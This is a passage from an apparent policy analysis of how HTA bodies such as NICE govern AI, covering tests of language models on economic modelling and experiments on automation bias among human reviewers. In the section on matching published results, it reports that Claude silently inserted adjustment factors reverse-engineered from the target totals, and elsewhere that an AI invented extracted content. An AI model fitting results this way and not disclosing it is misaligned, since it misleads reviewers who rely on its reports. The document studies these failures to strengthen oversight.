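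In such a simulation, analysts create artificial patients who resemble the real ones and set how much the treatment helps them, such as four extra months of life. They then test whether the method can work on data of this kind by running it on the artificial data and checking whether it returns about four months. Keeping the real outcomes hidden prevents the company from trying several methods and choosing the one that makes its medicine look best. NICE asks for these simulations for machine learning in general, while Canada's Drug Agency includes them in its paragraph on causal inference.

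These checks can all miss a factor that the data leave out. Suppose frailty affects both who gets the drug and who survives, but the hospital records do not include it. The data for the artificial patients will probably omit it too, so the method will pass the simulation. Several methods applied to the same records will share the fault and may agree on a wrong answer. The comparison with clinical evidence is more likely to expose the problem, because it uses information from outside the dataset. When the methods disagree, neither agency has a rule for choosing between them, so the external group and the committee have to judge which result to believe.

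IQWiG's broader rule on evidence applies whether or not AI is used. Its *General Methods* (2025) ranks randomised trials and systematic reviews of them as the highest level of evidence on treatment effects, and treats non-randomised comparisons as generally carrying a high risk of bias. On that view, better software for adjusting the data would not by itself make up for the missing randomisation.

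### Accountability and the amount of review

In October 2025 NICE's HTA Innovation Laboratory, which tests new assessment methods outside live appraisals, published 19 principles for using generative AI in economic models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) is advisory and does not override NICE's manual. But it gives more detail than the position statement about what people should do and, unlike that statement, directly addresses assessment bodies' use of AI.

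The accountability principle calls for subject experts to review and validate what the AI produces, and for a way to track and audit its outputs. Responsibility stays with those who use the tool and does not pass to its maker. When a company uses AI, the person using it is accountable for the content. An assessment body that uses AI to evaluate a submission remains responsible for the final appraisal decision.

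The next principle is human oversight at critical stages, such as planning the model, interpreting the results and making the final decision. Companies should use diagrams to show which tasks people did and which the AI did, and reviewers should have expertise that fits the stage. For example, a health economist may be the right person to check a formula, but a clinician needs to review questions about how a cancer progresses.

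The laboratory also wants a risk assessment to determine how much oversight an AI model needs, an idea it takes from the US Food and Drug Administration. For example, software that changes the layout of a results table needs a quick look, while software that proposes the health states for a new economic model needs someone to question each one. But the laboratory doesn't say how much checking each level of risk requires. One company might have a clinician review every assumption, another might check one in ten, and both could say they had matched oversight to risk.

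Some of the other principles would make such claims easier to test. NICE's laboratory suggests deciding in advance how to measure performance. Its list of measures includes the error rate and "human-in-the-loop time", the time people spend on the process. If the log shows that a reviewer approved 60 changes to a model in four minutes, for example, the statement that an expert reviewed them loses most of its value. The laboratory also wants companies to compare the software's accuracy with typical human error rates as well as with perfection. This is fair because people also make mistakes in spreadsheets.

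While generative AI is new to this work, the laboratory suggests that companies consider submitting a standard model alongside the AI-assisted one. An external group would then have two models to examine, and the laboratory tells assessment bodies to plan for the extra work. It expects that scrutiny may change as the tools mature, and asks agencies to define clear criteria for when and how to adjust it. Without such criteria, an agency under pressure to save time could cut back on checks simply because nothing had visibly gone wrong.

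### Searches and committee meetings

Assessment bodies can also use AI themselves, but their written rules cover this in less detail. IQWiG, which searches the literature for its own assessments, is a partial exception. IQWiG's *General Methods* (2023) lists additions on machine learning among the changes to its section on finding studies. The list of changes for the 2025 edition, version 8.0, includes new choices of databases and study registries but no revision on machine learning, which suggests that the 2023 provision still stands. Neither list shows how many studies IQWiG's analysts may let software exclude unread, which determines how much the provision matters for oversight.

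Some published studies are fraudulent, including those from "paper mills", businesses that produce fake research for sale. Under its rules, IQWiG does not routinely check whether the studies it retrieves are trustworthy, beyond assessing their risk of bias. It investigates suspicious cases and can rerun an analysis without a doubtful study to see whether the result changes. These safeguards depend on a person seeing the study during the search and becoming suspicious of it.

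The European Union's joint assessments of new medicines, which began in 2025, follow their own methodology rather than IQWiG's. The agencies of France and Australia also set their own methods, so the English, Canadian and German texts do not bind them.

NICE's laboratory proposes exploring the use of generative AI in live committee meetings to speed up decisions, under a principle on making AI compatible with existing systems. Citeline's *AI Could Be Used 'In The Deliberation' Of HTA Reviews In England* reports an earlier conference talk in which Páll Jónsson, then NICE's programme director for data and real-world evidence, described what this might involve. According to the article, NICE is unlikely ever to have "artificial intelligence committees", but AI could be "present in the deliberation" and help members look at a different scenario or group of patients on the spot. Jónsson contrasted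 this with telling a committee to come back in six months for an answer.

For the invented medicine, a member might ask what happens if the benefit stops three years after treatment ends. An answer within minutes could spare patients a long wait, but it is unclear who would check it. The external group normally has time to trace a surprising result through the model, but in a live meeting the members might see a new figure, discuss it and vote within the hour. The same laboratory wants all generative AI outputs rigorously validated but does not explain how to do this during a meeting.

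One workable arrangement would be to let the software run only scenarios that the external group had already tested. Another would be to treat a live result as provisional until an analyst confirmed it, though this would lose some of the speed. NICE has not committed to either, and the laboratory proposes only that someone explore the idea.

### The limit on automated recommendations

Most of these texts regulate evidence before it reaches the committee. A company that uses AI to write its model must declare this and validate the model. Neither NICE's position statement nor the Canadian one has an equivalent provision for an agency that uses AI to write its recommendation.

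NICE and Canada's Drug Agency would probably both object to AI making their decisions. NICE applies the principle of augmentation to "any use of AI methods", and writes that AI should support and enhance decision making. This could be read broadly to cover the committee's decision as well as the company's evidence, but a narrower reading excludes the decision because NICE limits the whole statement to generating and reporting evidence. Canada's Drug Agency sets the same limit. It defines AI to include systems that make decisions and recommendations, but its statement doesn't address using such systems to make the agency's own.

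The laboratory comes closest to an explicit limit when it names final decision making as a stage that needs human oversight, but its principles are advisory and concern economic models. It also states that an agency keeps responsibility for the final decision, but this does not ensure that anyone considers a recommendation before it takes effect. An agency can be fully responsible for a decision that no person there thought about, just as a company is responsible for an error in its payroll software.

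In England, the strongest barrier to handing decisions to software is NICE's ordinary procedure, which is older than any of these texts and does not mention AI. A committee of people who hear from patients and clinicians makes the recommendation, and NICE would have to rewrite the procedure before software could take the committee's place. The procedure offers less protection against a committee that adopts a software-drafted recommendation with little discussion, because on paper the committee would still have made the decision.

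An explicit rule could close part of this gap by requiring members to reach a provisional view before they see any recommendation from software, or by requiring the agency to disclose in its published guidance that such a recommendation existed. Companies already have to declare their use of AI, and an agency could apply the same duty to itself without deciding in advance which uses to forbid.

### What NICE plans to publish by March 2027

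NICE's statement of intent on AI describes future guidance that will build on and supersede its current position statement. In its delivery plan, NICE promises a best practice framework by March 2027 covering AI in "evidence generation, synthesis and review". Depending on how NICE interprets "review", the framework could apply to the work of people who assess evidence as well as those who submit it.

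NICE was still developing the framework when it described its plans. It will start with principles that apply to every use of AI and guidance on the uses it considers most urgent, and will keep revising the document as the technology changes. It is consulting its own teams, committees, academics, companies and assessment bodies abroad. Frequent revision suits a fast-moving subject but makes it harder to tell which rules applied when a company prepared a submission. For example, the current position statement has changed without a new date or version number.

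NICE also has a practical reason to write rules for its own use of AI, because the delivery plan sets a goal of halving the staff time needed for each piece of guidance by 2030. The plan places all its AI work within NICE's existing governance arrangements but does not specify which parts of an appraisal staff may hand over to AI.

The public dialogue that NICE announced in August 2026 may influence the answer. In these exercises, called NICE Listens, members of the public study a subject in depth, question experts who disagree, and draw up recommendations. Outside contractors run the sessions. NICE wants to know what principles people expect it to follow and how their views change once they have had time to think. This format suits the subject better than a poll because few people have a settled opinion on whether software should help to appraise medicines. NICE does not appear to have published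 any findings by early October 2026.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), gathered views on AI in healthcare through public discussion sessions and a call for evidence that drew 760 responses. It found that people expect safety checks, transparency, accountability and human oversight for any such technology. The MHRA was asking about tools used in patients' care, where people can picture a doctor checking the result. It is less clear what they would want from an appraisal, where software might draft a summary, rerun a model or suggest a recommendation. A person could reasonably accept the first two uses and reject the third.

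## Tests of AI on assessment tasks

NICE and Canada's Drug Agency expect companies to show that an AI method works before relying on it. Much of the published testing concerns economic models, and much of it comes from firms that sell the software or related consulting.

NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025), a report from its HTA Innovation Laboratory, reviews the 25 studies the laboratory found on the subject. Eighteen reported new research, and sixteen of those were case studies, which can show that a tool worked on one model but not how often it would fail on others. More than 90% of the studies were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors. Abstracts are too short to list every error, and firms have little reason to submit an abstract about a product that failed. NICE considers the risk of bias high. When the report came out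 in October 2025, NICE had not knowingly received a company model built with generative AI, so it had no evidence from live appraisals either.

None of the 25 studies tested the use of AI to check a finished model. The laboratory did so in one of three tests it ran with two firms, Value Analytics Labs and Estima Scientific. Both firms used their own tools.

### Adapting a US model to the UK

Drug companies often build one global model and change its inputs for each country. To test how much of this work software could do, the laboratory and Value Analytics Labs used a published US model of lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug. The model came from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a US organisation that assesses the value of medicines.

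Value Analytics Labs first fed the institute's report into its tool, ValueGen.AI, to rebuild the model. The rebuilt version gave $360,000 per QALY gained, compared with $236,000 in the original. NICE thinks the results differed probably because the two versions started from different costs for each age group before multiplying them according to disease stage. The firm judged the rebuilt model fit for purpose because the aim was to adapt a model, not copy one. That was a generous standard, since any fault in the rebuilt model would carry over into the UK version.

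The software drew up a plan for the adaptation. At the second stage, experts chose the five inputs to change: the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and the speed of disease progression. The tool then searched public sources for UK values. Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues call this search only "partially successful" in their conference abstract on the test, *Country-Specific Adaptation of Health Economic Models With Generative AI*. The tool converted some costs using purchasing power parity, an exchange rate that allows for differences in price levels, and filled gaps in the mortality data with global averages. A converted foreign cost may be far from what the NHS pays, and global death rates are a poor substitute for British ones. Once people had settled the inputs, the software updated the model and ran it without supervision.

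The UK version estimated a cost of £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY gained, depending on whether utilities varied with age. These figures are higher than those in NICE's final draft guidance on lecanemab. NICE did not have enough information to work out why, so the adapted model's accuracy is unknown.

All these results are so far above NICE's range that the mismatch in the first stage would not have affected a decision, but it could for a medicine with a lower cost per QALY. If the true cost were £24,000 per QALY and software overstated it by the same proportion, the result would be about £36,600. The medicine would then appear to be above the top of the range when it was actually below the bottom.

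### Checking a finished model

For the second test, NICE supplied a spreadsheet model that its economists had built to compare two ways of treating asthma. They had already checked it by hand against NICE's *Validation checklist* (2025), which has 14 tests. Each test involves changing an input and has an expected result. For instance, if an analyst sets every cost to zero, the total cost should be £0. Making all the treatments equally effective should remove any difference in health outcomes between them, apart from side effects, and raising the patients' starting age should reduce the years of life they have left.

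A conventional program changed the inputs and reran the spreadsheet. OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model, then compared the new results with the original ones and judged each test a pass or fail. It passed the asthma model on 12 of the 14 tests, as the human checker had. One of the other two tests, on side effects, was not run because the asthma model didn't include any, so Chhatwal, Samur and colleagues report the result as 12 out of 13 in *Can Generative AI Automate Health Economic Model Verification?*

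The remaining test failed because the person who set it up had changed the main utility values but not a separate table of values by age and sex. After a person found and corrected the mistake, the model passed. The two accounts differ on which test this was. NICE describes it as the one that sets all utilities to 0, but Chhatwal and colleagues list that test among the successes, and the item number NICE gives belongs to the test that sets them to 1.

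The software was somewhat useful here, because its result led people to find a mistake they had made. But the asthma model had already passed NICE's quality control. Running a tool on a sound model shows whether it raises false alarms, but not how many real errors it would catch. To measure that, testers would have to plant known errors, such as a formula that points to the wrong cell, in copies of a model and count how many the tool found.

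The checklist also covers only logic and arithmetic. The model of the invented medicine could pass all 14 tests even if the 0.5 QALYs it projects beyond the trial came from a far too optimistic curve. NICE left out harder tests that modellers often use, such as swapping the two treatments' inputs or altering the survival curves. As a next step, NICE suggests running the tool alongside a live human check.

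*AI-driven ISPOR-SMDM validation of an Excel-based cost-effectiveness model* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which software spent an hour checking a model against the recommendations of two professional societies and comparing the model's result with a published study. The model's result was $10,228 per QALY gained, and the study's was between $42,200 and $44,138. Most of the difference arose because the model used a "most favoured nation" price for the drug, which ties what Americans pay to lower prices abroad, while the study used the wholesale list price. Finding a fourfold difference and its cause within an hour is useful, but someone still has to decide which price the payer will face.

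### Building a model from a written outline

The third test most resembled writing a new model. NICE had wanted to use its lung cancer model, but that was still under review for publication, so the laboratory chose one from a guideline on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima Scientific's staff wrote an outline in Word and filled a spreadsheet with inputs, taking both from the published report. People had therefore already chosen the patients, treatments and model structure. Estima's tool then prompted a language model to write the code in small pieces, run each piece and check that the results made sense.

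Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% when the tool used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% when it used the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tool could not run the economic model with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Sonnet 3.7 had come closest to the published figures in Estima's earlier tests on three simpler economic models, so those results were a poor guide to performance on this one. A person read all 1,500 lines of code and found three errors. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness was the same as in the original.

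Estima attributes most of the gap to differences in assumptions and modelling approach, and little of it to coding errors. The firm has an interest in that explanation, and NICE's report gives no breakdown to check it against, but it is plausible because a written outline rarely settles everything the code has to specify. Suppose the outline for the invented medicine read "apply the treatment effect seen in the trial". Two programs could follow that instruction and run correctly but give different results. One might apply the effect for the rest of the patient's life, which gives 0.8 QALYs and £37,500 per QALY gained. The other might stop it when the trial ends, which gives 0.3 QALYs and, at the same cost, £100,000 per QALY gained.

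An anonymous health economist who blogs about building models with Claude also writes, in healthyuncertainty's *Experiment Summary*, that two modellers, or two language models, could follow identical instructions without a mistake and reach different results, because the instructions allow more than one reading. Checking the code against the instructions will not reveal this, since both versions follow them. NICE recommends line-by-line checking, and also wants an economist involved wherever the software has to make an important assumption. In Estima's test the assumptions were at least visible, because the tool also wrote a technical report stating them.

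### When a gap in the totals changes the decision

How much a difference of 23% or 37% matters depends on which figures it affects. Errors that affect both treatments may partly cancel out in the cost per QALY gained, but a small error in only one of them can change the decision. The table below shows the effect of errors in the QALY totals for the invented medicine, which are 2.7 with the new treatment and 1.9 with the current one. The extra cost stays at £30,000, and there is no severity weight.

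| Error in the model | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | £37,500 |
| Both totals 23% too high | 0.98 | £30,500 |
| New treatment only, 5% too high | 0.94 | £32,100 |
| New treatment only, 5% too low | 0.67 | £45,100 |
| New treatment only, 23% too high | 1.42 | £21,100 |
| New treatment only, 23% too low | 0.18 | £167,600 |

An error of 5% in one total is enough to bring this medicine inside NICE's range. But if both totals and the extra cost were 23% too high, the errors would cancel and the ratio would still be £37,500. NICE gives the size of the deviations in Estima's test but not their direction or whether they affected the treatments equally, so readers cannot tell how close the conclusion came to changing. NICE accepts that differences this large could matter in other cases. A more useful test would report the error in the extra cost and in the QALYs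 gained, and include medicines close to the threshold.

### Newer language models

NICE tested language models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which their makers have since replaced. Tests of later models come mostly from abstracts for a November 2026 conference of ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. These abstracts are short and often commercial, so the earlier caution about such reports still applies.

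*Important considerations in the selection of AI tools* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild published models with Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One was a cancer model in three versions with different structures. Claude reproduced 97.7%, 105.8% and 98.0% of the published gain in QALYs, and GPT-5.5 reproduced 87.3%, 82.5% and 103.7%, so Claude came closer in all three versions. The results are closer than Estima's, although the tests measured different things on different models. They are still not always close enough, because at 82.5% of its true gain, the invented medicine would appear to cost about £45,500 per QALY instead of £37,500. GPT-5.5 was off by 3.7% in one version and 17.5% in another, so a good result with one structure does not show that a language model will do as well with another.

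*Rapid and high-fidelity replication of economic models* (2026) tested a proprietary tool and reported that total costs were wrong by 0.6% on average. The average error in net monetary benefit, which is the money value of the QALYs gained minus the extra cost, was 2.0%, but the largest was 19.0%. An appraisal committee looking at a single model needs to know whether that model has an unusually large error, which an average does not show.

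### Why matching a published result is not enough

Most of these tests count a model as correct if it reproduces the published figures. Hawkins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show a limit of this method in *Bringing cost-effectiveness models to life*. They gave ChatGPT 5 a paper on the antidepressant venlafaxine and asked for code. The code ran the first time but did not reproduce the paper's results, because the paper did not fully report three inputs: the relapse rate on placebo, background mortality and the price of the drug. ChatGPT identified the gaps and estimated values that made the results match.

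Identifying the missing inputs was useful, but a match obtained this way is weak evidence that the rest of the model is right. If a fault added £200 to the cost of each patient, the fitting could hide it by setting the drug's price too low. The team also inspected the code and built a separate version to compare with it.

Healthyuncertainty's author met a worse form of the problem when using Claude to rebuild published models. Claude sometimes inserted adjustment factors that it had calculated backwards from the published totals, and it did not disclose them. The author had to write instructions forbidding this, then used the finished instructions to produce five models of imaginary diseases. The author ran the models' code but did not read it line by line, so some hidden adjustments may remain.

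Software can also give a convincing but wrong explanation of its code. healthyuncertainty's *Using Claude AI to replicate decision models* (2026) recounts how Claude queried a line from a textbook that used each discount factor for two consecutive model cycles. After investigating further, Claude described this as a half-cycle correction, a standard adjustment for patients who move between health states partway through a cycle, and made it the default in its instructions. The author accepted this explanation, but it appears to be mistaken. Using each factor twice is how a programmer would apply a yearly discount rate to six-month cycles. In a model with one-year cycles, the same line would discount at about half the intended speed. At NICE's rate of 3.5%, a QALY 20 years away would count as 0.71 instead of 0.50, which would favour medicines with distant benefits.

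*Identical outputs, divergent defensibility* (2026) describes an experiment in which an analyst built the same model twice with AI, once in small steps and once in a single request. The results were almost identical, but the analyst was much better able to defend the version built in steps. Only one analyst took part, and language models did some of the grading, so the result is tentative. The paper recommends that reviewers examine how a model works as well as whether its result can be reproduced. ISPOR's *Can Agentic AI Deliver HTA-Ready Health Economic Models?* describes it as unsettled whether an AI-built model that passes the same checks as a human-built one deserves equal treatment. The experiment suggests that it does not if the checks only compare totals.

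### How much time the software saves

Estima reported that people could prepare the inputs for its tool in under 30 minutes and that the tool then ran for about ten minutes. The run for the dependence model took 24 minutes. These figures omit the time someone spent reading 1,500 lines of code and the roughly three months Estima took to develop the tool. NICE's report does not record how long people spent on any of the three tests, though NICE says that future tests should record this. Without those times, it is unclear whether the software saved work overall or moved it from writing to checking.

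*Evaluating the impact of large language models* records 68.5 hours of active work, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, to build a new cancer model and a linked tool for deciding whether to continue developing a product. It compares this with a typical timeline of about four weeks, which would be 160 hours at 40 hours a week. However, no one built the same model without AI, and a timeline usually includes some waiting. The longest task, at 13 hours, was extending survival curves beyond the trial, which is also where a committee has to use the most judgement.

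AI seems to save more time when the model has already been designed. *Developing and evaluating an AI-assisted agentic pipeline for Excel-to-R migration* (2026) reports that translating a finished spreadsheet into R code took two hours per model instead of two weeks. The software logged every discrepancy between the two versions, which revealed errors that manual review had missed. An agency could use such a tool to check a company's spreadsheet against an independent copy, provided that people investigated the discrepancies instead of adjusting the copy until it matched.

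NICE's laboratory has proposed running a mock appraisal in parallel with a real one to find out how the use of AI would affect its own procedure. In one version, a company would use AI to prepare its submission and an external group would review it as usual. In another, only the external group would use AI. Either version would measure the whole process, including the questions and corrections that a test of a single task leaves out.

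### Finding studies and extracting their data

Accuracy is a poor measure of software that screens abstracts, because so few of the abstracts are relevant. Suppose 100 of 10,000 abstracts belong in a review. A program that rejected all 10,000 would be right 99% of the time but find none of the relevant studies. Sensitivity, the share of relevant studies that the program keeps, is a better measure. At 95% sensitivity, the program would miss five of the 100, and one of those might be a trial that changes the review's comparison of treatments. Developers can raise sensitivity by having the software keep doubtful abstracts, but this leaves people more to read.

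*Can AI-assisted SLRs meet HTA standards?* (2026) reports that a company used AI in two literature reviews for a NICE cancer appraisal and that NICE raised no concerns about the reviews' methods in its final draft guidance. The company had discussed its plans beforehand, set the screening to favour sensitivity and had people oversee the outputs. The case shows that AI-assisted reviews can pass an appraisal, but not that these reviews found every relevant study, because the external group cannot tell from the dossier that a study is missing and would have to search for it separately.

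Tests of data extraction have found errors that people can catch by checking the source. *Agentic artificial intelligence as a co developer of health economic models* (2026) describes a set of AI programs that built a model for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder largely without step-by-step instruction. Human reviewers found a few invalid references and some inputs that the programs had copied incorrectly. In *Accelerating dynamic HTA landscaping in oncology* (2026), two AI programs extracted information from assessment reports in several languages. Both did best on the French report, and one invented content when it processed the Spanish one. A reviewer who could not read Spanish would have had trouble noticing. Experiments on reviewers address how likely people are to catch such errors.

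Checking every output by hand is slow, so some developers use a second AI as the judge. In *HTA-Bench*, Wiehe, Cuk and colleagues describe a test they are building from seven real tasks in the German system, including sections of company dossiers and replies to IQWiG. Their AI judge agreed with human experts in 87% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.74, up from 0.51 before they adjusted it. They have not yet scored the systems that write the documents. Even a well-calibrated judge would sometimes disagree with experts, so it is better suited to comparing systems than to approving a particular dossier.

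### Drafting the external group's critique

AI can also be used to look for weaknesses in a submission. In *Mock EAG-style reviews using generative AI to anticipate HTA critique*, Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to draft a critique of a company's submission to NICE for lorlatinib, a lung cancer drug. They chose an appraisal published after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the answer. The draft took less than two hours.

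The real external group had raised 14 issues, and the software found 12 of them. It listed 19 in all. The researchers judged three of these to be false alarms and 16 to be valid, including four that were not among the external group's main issues. The researchers work for the consultancy that built the tool, and deciding what counts as a match or a valid point involves some discretion.

A list like this could be a useful second opinion for an external group short of time, but using it as the first draft is riskier. The 86% match counts all 14 issues equally, although one of the two that the software missed could have affected the recommendation more than the other 13 together. A reviewer who starts from the software's list has to find the missing issues unprompted. If she reads the dossier first, she can use the list to see what she overlooked.

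*Multi agent generative AI to simulate sponsor HTA interactions during reimbursement processes* (2026) reports a similar result for the questions that NICE sends to companies, with 80–85% agreement between the AI's questions and NICE's. The tool is for companies, which could use it to fix gaps before they submit. This would help everyone if it led to better evidence, but better-worded answers alone would help only the company.

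### Predicting and simulating committees

Some developers have tried to simulate the committee itself. In 2024, Reason, Klijn and colleagues from Estima and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb gave GPT-4 Turbo a real external group's report on a lung cancer treatment (*Can Large Language Models Simulate HTA Committee Discussions?*). They created virtual members with different jobs, levels of economic knowledge and attitudes to the drug industry, and a virtual chair to sum up. The discussion was coherent and the members kept their personalities, but the researchers found it hard to sustain disagreement, and the members tended to converge on recommending the product. A company that tested its case this way would probably come away too confident, though newer models may argue better.

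A simulated committee can easily seem realistic. *Developing a Large Language Model-Based Simulation for P&T Committees* reports that virtual members of a US committee that decides which drugs an organisation covers never spoke outside their expertise. Members of real committees do, and a lay member's question about something outside her expertise can be the most useful one of the day. *Developing a proof of concept workflow combining AI driven HTA committee simulation* describes simulated committees from several countries considering an imaginary treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, as an aid to price planning. No real committee has considered that treatment, so the output can't be checked against a real decision.

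Comparing predictions with real decisions is a better test, but it needs a baseline. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, so a program that always predicted "recommend" would be right 91% of the time. A program that was right 93% of the time would get only two more decisions right in every hundred. It is more useful to report how many refusals the program predicted and whether it predicted the conditions attached to approvals, because companies and patients are uncertain about these outcomes.

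Even if a program predicted a committee's decisions very accurately, its predictions would not show that the next decision was justified. The program might have learned that cancer drugs from experienced companies usually succeed, which helps to predict a decision but is not a reason to fund a medicine. If past decisions were unfair, the program would score best by repeating the unfairness. If the committee began to follow the predictions, its decisions would no longer be an independent test of them, and the program would appear more accurate each year because the committee agreed with it.

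There is also a reasonable argument for using predictions, since treating like cases alike is part of fairness. If members see a prediction after they have formed a view, and the two differ, they could be prompted to ask what makes the present case different. They would then have to answer that question from the evidence.

In *The future of AI-enabled health technology assessment*, Merchant, Yosef and colleagues report on a NICE project that looked five years ahead. The project found promise in AI that imitates clinical and patient perspectives while a company prepares its dossier, but concluded that AI for reasoning about evidence was "not yet ready for routine operational use" in assessment. NICE has nevertheless begun testing AI on something close to this. Its first internal tests cover "Committee Discussion and Interpretation of the Evidence", according to Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and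 colleagues in *Governance and safeguards to evaluate generative AI tools at NICE*. NICE's guideline reviews have a section with almost the same title that records how committee members reasoned, so the software may be working on that text rather than simulating a meeting.

NICE's procedure for testing AI tools avoids several weaknesses of the published tests. Staff must choose the measures of success in advance and keep development data separate from evaluation data. A tool begins as a proof of concept and can progress to shadow testing, in which it runs alongside NICE's real work. NICE added more detail on who is accountable after an outside reviewer asked for it. If a tool drafts the committee's reasoning, someone who attended the meeting would have to check the draft. Comparing it with the published text would not be enough, because a draft can resemble that text and still give reasons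 the members never discussed.

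## Experiments on the people who check AI output

Rules that require human review of AI output depend on the reviewer noticing when the AI is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in the output of a real or simulated AI and counting how many people accept them. We have found no published experiment of this kind on drug reimbursement. In the closest experiments, medical experts interpreted scans and slides, or people copied figures from tables, a task similar to data extraction in a literature review.

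### How often people accept a wrong answer

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

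In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of assessments its wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. These rates cannot be compared with the much higher radiology rates, which count only cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. The pathology measure counts all assessments, so if an AI errs in 10% of cases, the rate cannot exceed 10% even if the reviewer accepts every error.

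In the experiment most like checking extracted data, 2,784 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025, *Bias in the Loop*). Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI", although the researchers had prepared the figures. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results came with a wrong figure. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the definitions printed on the screen.

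The same difference is likely in HTA. An analyst with the trial report open can easily see that someone has typed 0.56 instead of 0.65. It is harder to notice that a correctly copied survival figure covers all the patients in the trial, when the appraisal concerns only those who had already tried another drug.

The experiment closest to government work took place partly at the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw AI advice, which sometimes contradicted it. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets. The experiment measured only errors from following wrong advice. It did not measure how often people miss something because the software failed to flag it, which matters more in screening abstracts. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under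 Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which faulty prompts from detection software made people reading medical images miss cancers that they had found without it.

### What makes errors easier or harder to catch

Seeing the AI's answer first seems to make its errors harder to reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 hard questions, and the AI got 76 of them wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right. It brought no meaningful gain on the others, where people usually adopted a wrong answer. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. The result supports asking reviewers for their own view first, although the experiment changed both the task and what people saw.

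Forming a view first does not remove the influence of a number seen later. Psychologists measure this influence with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for family doctors using AI to assess cancer risk. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

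Suppose a committee member would credit the invented medicine with 0.6 QALYs, and software proposes 0.8. If she gave the software's figure a weight of 0.5, she would settle on 0.7, and the weighted cost per QALY would fall from £41,667 to about £35,700, just above the top of NICE's range. Averaging the two estimates is reasonable if the software's is sound and independent of hers. But if the software took its figure from the company's optimistic survival curve, she has moved halfway towards the company's assumption.

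When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half the images, the experts did not abandon correct estimates more often, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when they went wrong. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent was almost uncorrelated with accuracy before adjustment. After adjustment for other differences between participants, the slower ones caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. More time is unlikely to help someone who does not understand the definition they must apply.

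Expertise helped in most of these studies, though the very experienced radiologists still misread more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The experiments may also exaggerate the problem for specialists doing their normal work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of the bias. Many of the remaining studies used online workers with no stake in the answer.

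A trial in real clinics supports the same conclusion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not and found no systematic difference, so the doctors were evidently not copying its assessments wholesale. The comparison can't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes they would have caught, because that requires knowing where the mistakes were.

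Beck and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The sceptics rejected more correct figures too, but were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

We found no experiments on whether showing reviewers the software's confidence in each answer helps them. A confidence score could direct their attention to doubtful cases if it is reliably lower when the software is wrong. Otherwise, it may make errors more convincing. Written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

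The effect of rare errors is also largely unknown. Three in ten of the later suggestions shown to the radiologists were wrong, as were more than half of the figures that counted in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Software that an agency would consider using should err much less often. Workshop material in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) states that errors are very difficult to detect when they are rare. This is plausible, but the workshops did not test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. Beck and colleagues tested for such an effect by making the first three answers all right or all wrong, and found no meaningful difference afterwards. But their task had only ten screens, so it did not test how an analyst's attention changes after a month of correct answers.

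### How many errors remain after a check

The number of errors that get through depends on how many the software makes and what share of them people catch:

errors remaining = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose software extracts 1,000 values from trial reports and gets 30 (3%) wrong. Reviewers who check every value and catch 60% of the errors leave 12. If they check only a random 20% of the values, they will come across about six errors and catch three or four, leaving about 26.

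The software's error rate may be higher than 3%. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case study, reports that an average of 13% of AI extractions were incorrect, and that the figure for cost data was 25%. At an error rate of 13%, the same full check would leave 52 errors.

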